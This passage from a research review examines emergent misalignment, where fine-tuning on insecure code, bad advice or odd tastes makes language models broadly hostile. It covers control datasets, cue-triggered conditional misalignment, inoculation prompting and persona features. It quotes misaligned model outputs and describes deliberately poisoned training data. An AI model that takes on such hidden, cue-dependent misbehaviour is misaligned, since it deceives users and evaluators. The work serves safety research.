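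Betley and colleagues trained further models on two control datasets to narrow this down.

| Training set | User's request | Assistant's reply | Broad misalignment on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Flawed code, no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding task | Code without the flaws | No |
| Educational | Asks for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | No |

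Chat fine-tuning makes the assistant's reply more probable given the user's request. The secure set uses the same requests with different replies, so it controls for generic drift, the coding format, the subject of the requests and the amount of training. If fine-tuning on code were enough to make GPT-4o hostile, the secure models would have become hostile too.

The educational set trains the model to produce the same flawed code and changes only the request before it. These models also stayed aligned on the standard questions, so flawed code alone cannot be enough to cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues inferred that the cause is the intent the model perceives behind the code. A well-meaning assistant might give vulnerable examples to a teacher who asks for them, but malice is a natural explanation for hiding a vulnerability in code for a user who asked for working code. A model that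 learns to act maliciously in one setting may do so in others.

This inference has a gap. The changed request gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing flawed code, but it also appears whenever the assistant writes such code. A model could therefore learn to behave badly only when someone mentions a class or a legitimate purpose. The standard questions mention neither, so they would not distinguish such a model from a harmless one.

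### How much the secure models changed

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison on GPT-4o and also tested the original model, so generic drift can be measured directly. On the eight standard questions, 7.5% of the insecure model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure model's. The table gives percentage scores on five other tests, where higher is better.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | Secure code | Insecure code |
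|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| 240 sentence completions on alignment | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Machiavelli (conduct in text-based games) | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| StrongREJECT (refusing harmful requests) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Training on secure code changed four of the five scores, though by much less than training on insecure code did. On TruthfulQA the secure model improved by 7.5 points, so the damage from insecure code is 12 points when measured from the original model and 19.5 when measured from the secure one. On Machiavelli the secure model got worse, so measuring from it instead of the original model reduces the damage from about 18 points to 14.

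Refusals hardly changed in either model, although they fell sharply in some of Kaplan's models after training on correct medical advice. Evidently, a fall in refusals and a rise in hostility can each occur without the other.

Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on both datasets and defined emergent misalignment as a significant gap between the two resulting alignment scores:

Δ = (mean score after secure code) − (mean score after insecure code).

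Subtracting the secure-code score removes the effects the two kinds of training share. The gap was significant in both training runs for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and in one run for three others. These results depend on the test and the training settings. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the eight standard questions and a looser definition of a misaligned answer, and found emergent misalignment in the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B after training on the same insecure code.

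Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), but initial alignment did not predict Δ (−0.15, not significant). Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that highly aligned models may lose more under fine-tuning of any kind, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm. Without the secure models for comparison, the first correlation might have suggested that well-aligned models are especially vulnerable to bad data.

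Their training records also show why a control needs as much training as the arm it is compared with. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, Δ stayed near zero through step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply, although the model had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8. A control stopped at that step could have looked harmless only because its training was short.

### Testing the educational models with a teacher's prompt

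Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the educational models had learned a conditional behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the three original datasets and asked the eight questions in two ways, either alone or wrapped in text resembling the educational training requests, drawing 100 answers to each question from every model. The wrapper mentioned preparing materials for a class and said the purpose was legitimate. The training requests had said that the code would contain deliberate vulnerabilities, but the wrapper said that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. It did not instruct the model to say anything harmful.

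They trained several copies of each model with different random seeds. GPT-4.1 had four insecure, seven secure and seven educational copies, and GPT-4o had ten insecure, six secure and six educational copies.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, using three separate prompts. One scored alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. Another scored coherence, and the researchers dropped answers scoring 50 or below. A third identified answers containing substantial code, which they also dropped. They excluded clear refusals too, because the alignment prompt produced no score for them. The misalignment rates therefore describe coherent answers in prose, and a model that often replied with code or a refusal would have fewer answers in its total.

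With plain questions, the educational GPT-4.1 models were close to 0% misaligned, as in the original study. Their average rose to 7.1% when the questions were placed in the teacher's wrapper. Asked about gender roles in the wrapper, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. The secure GPT-4.1 models stayed near zero with both versions of the questions, so neither the wrapper nor its combination with ordinary fine-tuning on code explains the rise. Training on teaching requests could still explain it, because the secure models never saw such requests in training. Fine-tuning models on teaching requests answered with secure code would test this.

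GPT-4o's educational models, by contrast, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teacher's wrapper and 0.4% when the question appeared inside a template for a web application. These low rates mean that the original control, which Betley and colleagues ran on GPT-4o, largely holds up when re-tested on that model. Dubiński and colleagues do not explain why the two models differ.

The rates also varied widely between questions. In a later set of GPT-4.1 runs on part of the same data, the educational models averaged 8.0% with the wrapper, but the rates were 30.4% on gender roles, 16.5% on the model's wish and 14.4% on ruling the world. If each question has equal weight, the other five averaged about half a percent. With different questions, the researchers could have used the right wrapper and still missed the effect.

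The result weakens the claim that the educational data did no harm, but much of the evidence that the request matters still holds. In the same set of runs, GPT-4.1 models trained on flawed code after a plain request were misaligned 57.7% of the time on standard questions and 64.1% with the teacher's wrapper. With the wrapper, the educational models were misaligned 8.0% of the time, about one-eighth as often, even though the wrapper imitates their training data. An innocent reason for the code therefore seems to reduce misalignment greatly, and part of what remains appears only when the prompt resembles the training data.

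### Why a legitimate request helps

Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend entirely on intent. They study inoculation prompting, in which researchers add a short instruction calling for an unwanted trait to the training data, then remove it at test time. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

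Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. If the request x already makes a reply likely, training has little left to change. Otherwise, training has to make the reply more likely, and it can do that by changing the model's behaviour broadly. On this view, the teaching request is an inoculation prompt written into the user's message. It makes flawed code a more likely reply, so training on that code should change the model's general character less.

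Two tests on the educational models support the comparison. The models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the plain insecure set, so the request had not stopped them from learning the task. When Tan and colleagues added a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class, the educational models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, and the original model gave none. Inoculated models behaved the same way in both tests. Tan and colleagues counted answers with an alignment score below 50 as misaligned, while Dubiński and colleagues used a threshold of 30, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

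The content of the added text also matters. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error, and this reduced emergent misalignment. A placebo instruction with much of the same wording but no mention of errors did not reduce it, and neither did a meaningless trigger string. The placebo is a format-matched control applied to a prompt. The result counts against the idea that any distinctive marker in the training data would confine the bad behaviour to prompts containing that marker.

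The successful instruction described errors but not malice, which fits the surprise account. It also fits the intent account, since a model known to make mistakes needs no bad motive. Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the intent account. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also became emergently misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent in the data anyway, and they found that an instruction describing a "malicious, evil assistant" reduced the effect. Models may treat strange answers as signs of a strange or hostile character. Harmless content can therefore still have side effects in belief experiments.

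The strongest evidence for the surprise account comes from a comparison in the appendix to *Conditional misalignment*. Claude, Anthropic's model, had written the flawed code in the original dataset, so GPT-4.1 was learning from another model's text. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write its own flawed answers to the teaching requests. They kept only answers that consisted of code and contained a real vulnerability, then paired each version of the code with both kinds of request and trained three copies of GPT-4.1 on each of the four combinations. They ran the experiment twice, with slightly different instructions for generating the code, which left about 4,500 tasks in the first run and 5,900 in the second. The table shows misalignment rates with the teacher's wrapper.

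| Request in training | Author of the flawed code | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Claude | 64.1% | 43.9% |
| Plain | GPT-4.1 | 44.5% | 29.0% |
| Educational | Claude | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Educational | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0.05% |

The assistant's reason for writing flawed code is equally innocent in both educational rows, so perceived intent alone would not predict the difference between them. The surprise account does predict it, because GPT-4.1 had already produced this code in answer to these requests. The same code would still be out of character after a plain request, which may be why those models remained misaligned. But the two authors' code probably also differed in style and kinds of flaw, so the comparison changes more than the degree of surprise.

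The first row shows roughly how reproducible these figures are. Both versions trained GPT-4.1 on code Claude wrote after a plain request, and the main planned difference was which tasks passed the filter. The rate still differed by 20 points. On the standard questions, it was 57.7% in the first version and 35.8% in the second. The contrast between the two educational rows is more reliable because it appeared in both versions.

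The effect also appeared when the training data was bad security advice that a user had requested for a workshop. GPT-4.1 models trained on another model's text had a misalignment rate of 0% on standard questions and 11.6% on questions with a matching wrapper. Models trained on GPT-4.1's own text had a rate of 0% on both. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates with the wrapper were 3.3% and 1.3%, so it mattered much less which model wrote the text.

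If the side effects can depend this much on which model wrote the text, the same model should write the documents for every arm of a belief experiment. Otherwise, the irrelevant and target implants would differ in more than their claims.

### When a control only looks inert

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misaligned answers that appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. The original work showed signs of it, as GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions evoked a coding context. The educational models pose a bigger problem, because their rate on the ordinary questions was close to zero, which the researchers had taken as evidence that the data was safe. A control model can look unaffected by its training because no test question resembles the training data.

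Mixing in harmless data makes the problem worse. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code combined with ordinary helpful conversations. The misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% without a cue, even when 90% of the data was insecure code, but the same mixture produced a rate of 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rate was at most 2.1% without the cue and 43.3% with it at the 90% mixture.

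Slocum and colleagues mixed web pages into their synthetic documents, which might confine a change in moral judgement to prompts that look like the documents. We can't infer this from the code experiments alone, because they diluted one kind of chat data with another, but experimenters who mix in web pages should test for it.

Later training on harmless data can also leave some misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code and still found misaligned answers under the coding prompt. The rate was only 0.41%, compared with about 0.1% or less on standard questions.

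The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and the 20% that were for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip. A belief about free will might therefore affect verdicts only in cases that mention brains or upbringing.

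Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that resemblance works as a matter of degree. Before any harmful training, they ran a model on its future training data and on 822 test prompts and recorded its internal activations. For a test prompt with activation h, and with μ the average activation over the training prompts, the distance is

d = 1 − cos(h, μ).

Li and colleagues then trained the model and had a judge score how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, including insecure code, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evil score was −0.73. For models without the harmful training it was −0.07, so the nearby prompts did not simply produce worse answers regardless of training. They also rewrote the insecure code data as advice, which brought it closer to ordinary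 questions and made the misalignment more frequent.

An experimenter could use this measure to check a set of dilemmas before training. If the dilemmas are much closer to the free-will documents than to the cake documents, the test is easier for the cake arm. One limit of the measure is that Li and colleagues report the correlation from the internal layer where it was strongest, although many layers showed the pattern. Another is that distance did not predict how answers would change when they reworded a question or added a few random tokens. The measure can help match the subject and general form of a test, but experimenters would still need to try several wordings.

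A test that resembles the training data needs its own control, since the cue might change any model's answers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts with cues like those in the training data raised misalignment after fine-tuning on risky advice. Before that fine-tuning, these prompts and the default prompt gave the same near-zero rates. The secure models served as this control for the teacher's wrapper.

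### The equivalent controls in a belief experiment

In the free-will experiment, the equivalent of secure code would be a set of accurate articles that discuss brains, courts and choices without denying free will. The experiment needs this control as well as the cake implant, which removes the subject. The code experiments did not need a control on a different subject, because discussing programming was unlikely to cause hostile answers about wishes or ruling the world.

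*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on aligned data can produce narrow misalignment when a model represents queries from two domains in similar ways. Behaviour appropriate in one domain then carries over to the other, where it is not. A control arm trained on good content may therefore still be harmful, so experimenters should compare each control arm with the original model as well as with the target arm.

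The educational set is harder to adapt to belief implants. One option is to keep the free-will documents but label them as false, which preserves nearly all the words and changes how the model is meant to take them. But the educational models still learned to write flawed code, whereas a model that reads labelled documents may never acquire the belief. If its verdicts on punishment then stayed the same, as expected if belief drives the verdicts, the result would show that exposure to the words is not enough to change them. But the arm would lack the belief, which is the counterpart of the insecure code that the educational set was designed to hold constant. Researchers would need to measure belief depth in every arm to know whether the model had acquired the belief, just as Tan and colleagues checked that the educational models still wrote insecure code.

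A closer equivalent would keep the belief but remove its moral implication. The documents could describe a world in which nobody has free will and philosophers have concluded that offenders deserve punishment anyway. If the original implant led the model to give offenders shorter sentences and this version did not, the implication that offenders don't deserve punishment would be a plausible cause. But these documents also contain a view about punishment, so the model could copy that view without using the belief. The code experiments avoid this problem because neither the plain nor the educational requests involve the topics of the test questions.

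A label marking documents as false would also be treated differently in training from the educational frame. The educational frame is in the user's request, which a chat model isn't trained to generate, but the label would count towards the loss unless experimenters excluded it.

A larger difference is that insecure code, like the wrong trivia answers, trains the model to harm or mislead a user, whereas a news report about a brain study does not. The report therefore gives the model no comparable reason to infer that it is itself malicious. This makes emergent misalignment a weaker precedent for belief implants than the shared use of fine-tuning might suggest, although the result for unpopular tastes is a reason not to dismiss it.

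Tan and colleagues ran one small experiment that connects the two kinds of training. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with either "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the system prompt. Naming Bob kept Spanish out of the model's later answers about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. Naming Alice had a weaker effect on capitals. In a similar experiment with German, naming the character did not help keep German out of later answers when the researchers skipped the first stage. An association trained into a model can thus change what the model learns from later data. If an experimenter implants a belief and then trains every arm on the same chat data, the models in different arms may learn different things from that data, and this could cause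 some of the final difference in their verdicts.

The re-test of the educational models also suggests testing each arm on dilemmas that share the style or setting of its training documents, as well as on plain ones. The free-will arm should get dilemmas such as a sentencing decision presented as a news report about a neuroscience study. The cake arm should get some about a dispute in a bakery, or some written like a cookery column. Every arm and the original model should answer all the dilemmas, because a change of style can change verdicts even without training. If the cake arm's verdicts shift only in the bakery cases, its stability on the plain dilemmas is poor evidence that implanting a false fact leaves moral judgement unchanged.

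## Correct advice, recast formats and randomly chosen documents

The code experiments kept most of the training data fixed and changed either the reply or the request. Researchers have since done the same with other material, pairing bad advice with good advice on the same questions, recasting advice as code, and having a model rewrite human-written text. All of this work measures misaligned answers after chat training or prompting, so it applies to belief implants only by analogy. But it shows how much a dataset's form can contribute to what looks like an effect of its content.

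### Good and bad answers to the same questions

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance. For each subject, GPT-4o then wrote one set of correct answers, one with obvious errors and one with subtle errors. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, using three random seeds, and tested them on 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did.

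Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, though the scoring may explain some of this. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, and the researchers counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new ones. In another experiment, the researchers gave o3-mini, a reasoning model, no answers to copy and rewarded it for being either accurate or inaccurate. Rewarding inaccuracy also produced misalignment, so the effect does not depend on copying GPT-4o's wording.

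*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared good and bad advice in four open models. Each arm trained on 5,400 questions and answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written about medicine, law or security. The harmful answers were subtle because the dataset's creators had filtered out the blatant ones. Each model then answered each of the eight standard questions 30 times. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with the percentage of incoherent answers in parentheses.

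| Subject | Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Aligned | 0.42 (2.50) | 0.00 (5.83) | 0.00 (1.67) | 0.00 (1.25) |
| Medicine | Misaligned | 22.92 (7.50) | 20.74 (8.15) | 27.50 (7.08) | 35.00 (5.42) |
| Law | Aligned | 0.00 (0.83) | 0.00 (6.25) | 0.42 (3.33) | 0.00 (1.67) |
| Law | Misaligned | 23.75 (11.25) | 21.25 (7.92) | 16.67 (12.92) | 25.42 (7.08) |
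| Security | Aligned | 0.00 (2.08) | 0.42 (7.50) | 0.00 (2.08) | 0.00 (0.83) |
| Security | Misaligned | 27.08 (17.92) | 26.67 (17.92) | 18.75 (15.42) | 27.08 (3.75) |

A rate of 0.42% is one answer in 240. Differences of a few points between the misaligned arms mean little, because each arm was trained only once. An appendix gives different figures for Qwen's misaligned medical arm, 25.42% misaligned and 16.25% incoherent.

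As with secure code, subtracting the aligned arm removes any change that both kinds of training share. Let s be the effect of training on medical text, g the generic drift from training of this length and format, h the effect of harmful answers and c the effect of correct ones. If these effects simply add up, then

(misaligned arm) − (aligned arm) = (s + g + h) − (s + g + c) = h − c.

For Gemma 3 this comes to 35 points. But the result still includes c, and correct advice may have effects of its own. Kaplan's correct-advice models, for example, refused fewer harmful requests than the untouched models. The subtraction also assumes that the subject matter has the same effect whether the answers are good or bad.

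Training can change a model's answer probabilities a lot even when its misalignment rate stays near zero. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful or harmless data from four subjects, with the same number of tokens in each arm. The judge scored 26.9% of answers as misaligned after harmful training and 1.0% after harmless training. Yet the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers rose by 128.2 nats (natural-log units) in the harmful arm and by 115.2, about 90% as much, in the harmless arm. Fixed aligned answers also became more probable, which suggests that much of the rise had little to do with morals. An experimenter who reads moral verdicts from the probabilities of answer options, as Shaw and colleagues did, would need a control arm even if the model's sampled answers looked stable.

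Vetter and colleagues also applied the subtraction to the models' activations. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many "features" that researchers label by examining the text that activates them. For each feature, they subtracted its average activity in the aligned arm from its average in the misaligned arm, which should cancel out features that respond only to medicine or law. Yet most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection with alignment and tracked things such as conversation structure or particular tokens. Good and bad answers to the same question evidently differ in more than their harmfulness.

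### The same content as advice and as code

Paired answers share a format, so comparing them cannot show how much the format matters. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the format while trying to keep the content. In one example of bad medical advice, the assistant tells a would-be blood donor that a new exercise routine or any dietary supplement rules out donating for at least six months. In the recast version, the user asks for code, and the program contains the same false advice. They also recast a dataset of unpopular tastes as code and turned the insecure code into advice.

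The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average. Changing a dataset's format can therefore halve its effect even when its claims stay much the same. If researchers compared good and bad medical advice in only one of these formats, they would measure the effect of bad advice only in that format.

Changing the format also changed the content somewhat, at least for insecure code. In one advice version, the assistant recommends a flawed check on web addresses and dismisses the fix as "unnecessary fussiness", whereas the original reply contains the flaw but does not defend it. This added encouragement could explain some of the extra misalignment. A fuller design would also include correct answers in both formats, since comparing those two arms would show the effect of the format without any harmful content.

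Li and colleagues explain the result by distance, which they measure using the angle between a test prompt's activation and the average activation for the training prompts. Requests for advice are closer to most test questions than coding tasks are. The rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and later evil scores supports this account, with some qualifications.

The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance would predict the score of a single answer less well. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly. Insecure code showed no strong link between distance and open-endedness, so it provides cleaner evidence. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign when straight-line distance replaced the angle, because straight-line distance mostly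 tracked the overall size of the activations. The judge's evil scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (rank correlation 0.60).

Recasting advice as code also changes the assistant's task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated task from subject by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each of the 12 combinations had aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. The researchers trained models on misaligned answers from one combination and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. It also spread readily between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the assistant tell the user what to do.

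Part of the difference between tasks may come from the test. A summary of a passage about maths can hardly be both coherent and harmful, and prompts that a judge rated as leaving more room for harm had higher misalignment rates. But the pattern also appeared in an artificial dataset where Askin and colleagues directly controlled how similar the tasks and subjects were. A control that matches the target data's subject but not its task therefore leaves out an important factor.

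### Human-written and model-written text

Vetter and colleagues also asked whether ordinary web pages could produce emergent misalignment. They took one million pages from a public web crawl, split equally among 24 topics, and looked for those that most strongly activated features linked to misaligned answers. The highest-ranked pages included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

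For each of three models, Vetter and colleagues took the 50,000 highest-ranked pages for one feature and had language models score them for quality and harmful content. A model then wrote a user question that each page could plausibly answer, and the researchers kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini tidied the human text but preserved its content and tone. In the other, it used the page only as a seed and wrote a new question and answer. The researchers repeated both versions with randomly chosen pages to see what the procedure does without the selected content.

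The table shows the results with 1,000 training examples. All figures are percentages, with incoherent answers in parentheses. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is 0.00001 (low), 0.00005 (middle) or 0.0001 (high).

| Training text | Learning rate | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, selected pages | Low | 0.42 (46.46) | 2.50 (20.00) | 1.67 (58.75) |
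| Human text, selected pages | High | 2.29 (73.33) | 4.58 (32.08) | 1.25 (82.92) |
| Human text, random pages | Low | 0.42 (50.00) | 1.35 (20.81) | 0.42 (15.83) |
| Human text, random pages | High | 3.75 (66.25) | 1.67 (37.08) | 2.50 (60.00) |
| New pairs, model's own selected pages | Low | 2.08 (4.58) | 2.08 (4.58) | – |
| New pairs, model's own selected pages | Middle | 7.08 (6.67) | 7.08 (7.92) | – |
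| New pairs, model's own selected pages | High | 6.25 (16.25) | 10.42 (9.58) | – |
| New pairs, other Gemma's selected pages | Low | 1.25 (1.67) | 1.25 (1.67) | – |
| New pairs, other Gemma's selected pages | Middle | 10.83 (5.00) | 3.30 (7.50) | – |
| New pairs, other Gemma's selected pages | High | 8.33 (10.83) | 5.83 (10.42) | – |
| New pairs, random pages | Low | 0.83 (9.17) | 0.83 (8.33) | 0.00 (17.92) |
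| New pairs, random pages | High | 3.75 (9.17) | 3.96 (8.75) | 6.67 (15.42) |

With 500 examples, misalignment ranged from 0.42% to 3.33% for selected human text, from 0.21% to 3.12% for random human text and from 0.42% to 2.92% for new pairs from random pages. Incoherence ranged from 4.17% to 79.17% for selected human text, from 13.54% to 73.12% for random human text and from 8.75% to 25.42% for the new pairs.

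Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written pages do not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas model-written pairs on the same content do. However, their misalignment rates include incoherent answers in the total, and only coherent answers can count as misaligned, so frequent incoherence lowers the rate. At the high learning rate, Gemma 2 gave coherent answers only about 27% of the time after training on selected human text. About 8.6% of those coherent answers were misaligned, compared with about 7.5% after training on new pairs from selected pages. Model-written text therefore produces the higher misalignment rate in Gemma 2 at that setting only if incoherent answers stay in the total. In Gemma 3, it still produces the higher rate when only coherent answers are counted, at about 11.5% against 6.7% for human text.

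Misaligned answers from a model that is losing coherence may not indicate emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written maths answers, code and other material. After only five to ten training steps, some models gave both incoherent and misaligned answers, and harmless datasets caused this nearly as much as harmful ones. A model trained on ordinary Python functions sensibly advised one user to put up a "No Trespassing" sign, then suggested urinating on the lawn to assert dominance. Models with little incoherence gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

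Both problems shrank when GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of these datasets, although many of the edits were hard to notice. The researchers suspect that training a model on text unlike its own output disrupts it. This fits the results for web pages, where selected human text was not consistently worse than random human text.

### Whether 3.96% is a floor

When Vetter and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on new pairs from random pages, 3.96% of its answers were misaligned and 8.75% were incoherent. Crediting the remaining 6.5 points of the 10.42% to the selected content assumes that the procedure would cause the same 3.96% misalignment whatever the pages were about.

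The 3.96% rate is unlikely to be a fixed floor. In the same model, the rate was 0.83% at the low learning rate (8.33% incoherent) and 1.25% at the high learning rate with half as many examples (12.08% incoherent). The 3.96% is also only 19 answers out of 480, all from one training run and eight questions.

Training on model-written questions and answers does not always raise the rate of misaligned answers by 4 points. Gemma 3's aligned medical, legal and security arms used the same high learning rate and about five times as many examples, and they produced no misaligned answers. Something more specific to the random pairs probably raised the rate.

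One possible contributor to the 3.96% is the prompt GPT-4o-mini used to turn the random web pages into questions and answers. Its instructions were to keep any dark or violent tone, not to soften or moralise, and to include no warnings. A random sample of the web includes some unpleasant pages, and this prompt would preserve their tone in the assistant's answers. Even answers on innocuous subjects could teach the model to leave out cautions. The 3.96% therefore combines the effects of the question-and-answer format, GPT-4o-mini's phrasing, the instructions about tone and whatever the random pages contained. Running the same pages through a prompt for ordinary helpful answers would show how much the instructions contributed.

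The selected and random pairs differed in screening as well as in the feature used for selection. The selected pages had passed quality checks and been scored for harmful content. Vetter and colleagues drew 1,100 random pages and used all of them for training or evaluation, without comparable screening. Some of the 6.5 points may come from this difference.

Pooling the low and high learning rates for the two Gemma models, they found that the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high for selected pages as for random pages, with a 95% interval from 1.53 to 3.51. They acknowledge that repeated answers to the same questions make this interval too narrow. They also say the selected content contributed the larger share of the misalignment. At the high learning rate, this is true of Gemma 3 but not of Gemma 2. Gemma 2 gave 3.75% misaligned and 9.17% incoherent answers with random pages,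 compared with 6.25% and 16.25% with selected pages.

### Documents as evidence or as examples to follow

The new pairs put their content in the assistant's own replies, whereas synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) usually presents it as ordinary text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested a similar difference without training. They put eight harmful answers in a Gemini model's prompt, either as assistant replies or as excerpts from reference documents. The misalignment rate on unrelated questions was higher with assistant replies than with documents, by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 for extreme sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

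The documents could still have an effect if the prompt told the model to continue their style and attitude. This instruction raised the rate for financial documents from 0% to 68.0%. Liu and colleagues also used safe documents within two words of the same length and concluded that harmful content was necessary but not sufficient.

The result suggests that SDF may have fewer side effects when the documents keep their document format, although several other models showed no gap between the two presentations, and giving a model text in a prompt differs from changing its weights. Where a fine-tuning service accepts only assistant replies, as OpenAI's did for Wang and colleagues, the control documents need to go into replies too.

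### The dispute over personas

The most common explanation for emergent misalignment is a change of persona. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice can strengthen a malicious character because such a character would probably give that advice. The character's other habits then appear in unrelated answers.

The OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model caused misalignment, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced misalignment. Among models trained on the synthetic datasets they examined, the change in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Some reasoning models trained to give wrong answers produced reasoning that referred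 to adopting a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter and colleagues obtained similar results in open models. Strengthening a single feature linked to "evil assistant" prompts made 62.08% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned and 9.58% incoherent, although the model had trained only on aligned data. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. But these results do not show that fine-tuning works through the same feature. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the raw web pages that most activated a feature, the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but training on human text did not reliably produce coherent misalignment.

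Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same responses after a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained on. The intervention may have prevented it from learning to give bad advice at all, which would have left nothing to generalise.

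Li and colleagues argue against the persona account. If training had turned the model into a generally evil character, its answers should be evil whether or not the prompt resembles the training data. They compared models trained on insecure code with untrained models that were either told to be evil or shown eight evil answers. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the answer's evil score was −0.75 for the trained models, −0.08 for the models told to be evil and +0.43 for those shown examples. This contrast did not hold for Olmo 3.1 32B, which had a correlation of −0.65 after training and −0.66 when told to be evil.

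They also dispute that all misaligned models change in the same internal direction. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77 in Olmo, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Nadaf reports strong agreement between three misaligned models, but those models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

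*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish emergent misalignment from playing a part. It reports that training a model to speak as a character could produce fluent imitation with little change in what the model internally represented as true. Emergent misalignment, however, changed those representations broadly, well beyond the subject of the harmful data.

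Persona measurements can also miss differences in behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) presented the same false facts in two ways. The two datasets looked alike on eight persona measures, including one for evil, but one made models more misaligned.

The case against a complete switch to an evil persona is persuasive, but a persona could still become more likely when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues, for instance, found that models trained on poisonous seafood recipes gave more misaligned answers when the test questions had a maritime theme. Different datasets may also strengthen different personas, and the OpenAI researchers found that insecure code activated an unusual mix of features. In a belief experiment, a personality questionnaire unrelated to the documents could miss such changes, so the experimenter should also measure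 persona on prompts similar to the documents and to the moral dilemmas.

### Matching synthetic documents

In the free-will experiment, articles about rivers in the same genres and of the same length would meet a basic definition of a format-matched control, but given these results, the match should be closer. If a third of the free-will documents are opinion pieces recommending a policy, a third of the river documents should recommend one too, perhaps on how to survey a riverbank. Otherwise, one model would be trained to make recommendations and the other to explain, and a difference in their verdicts might come from that.

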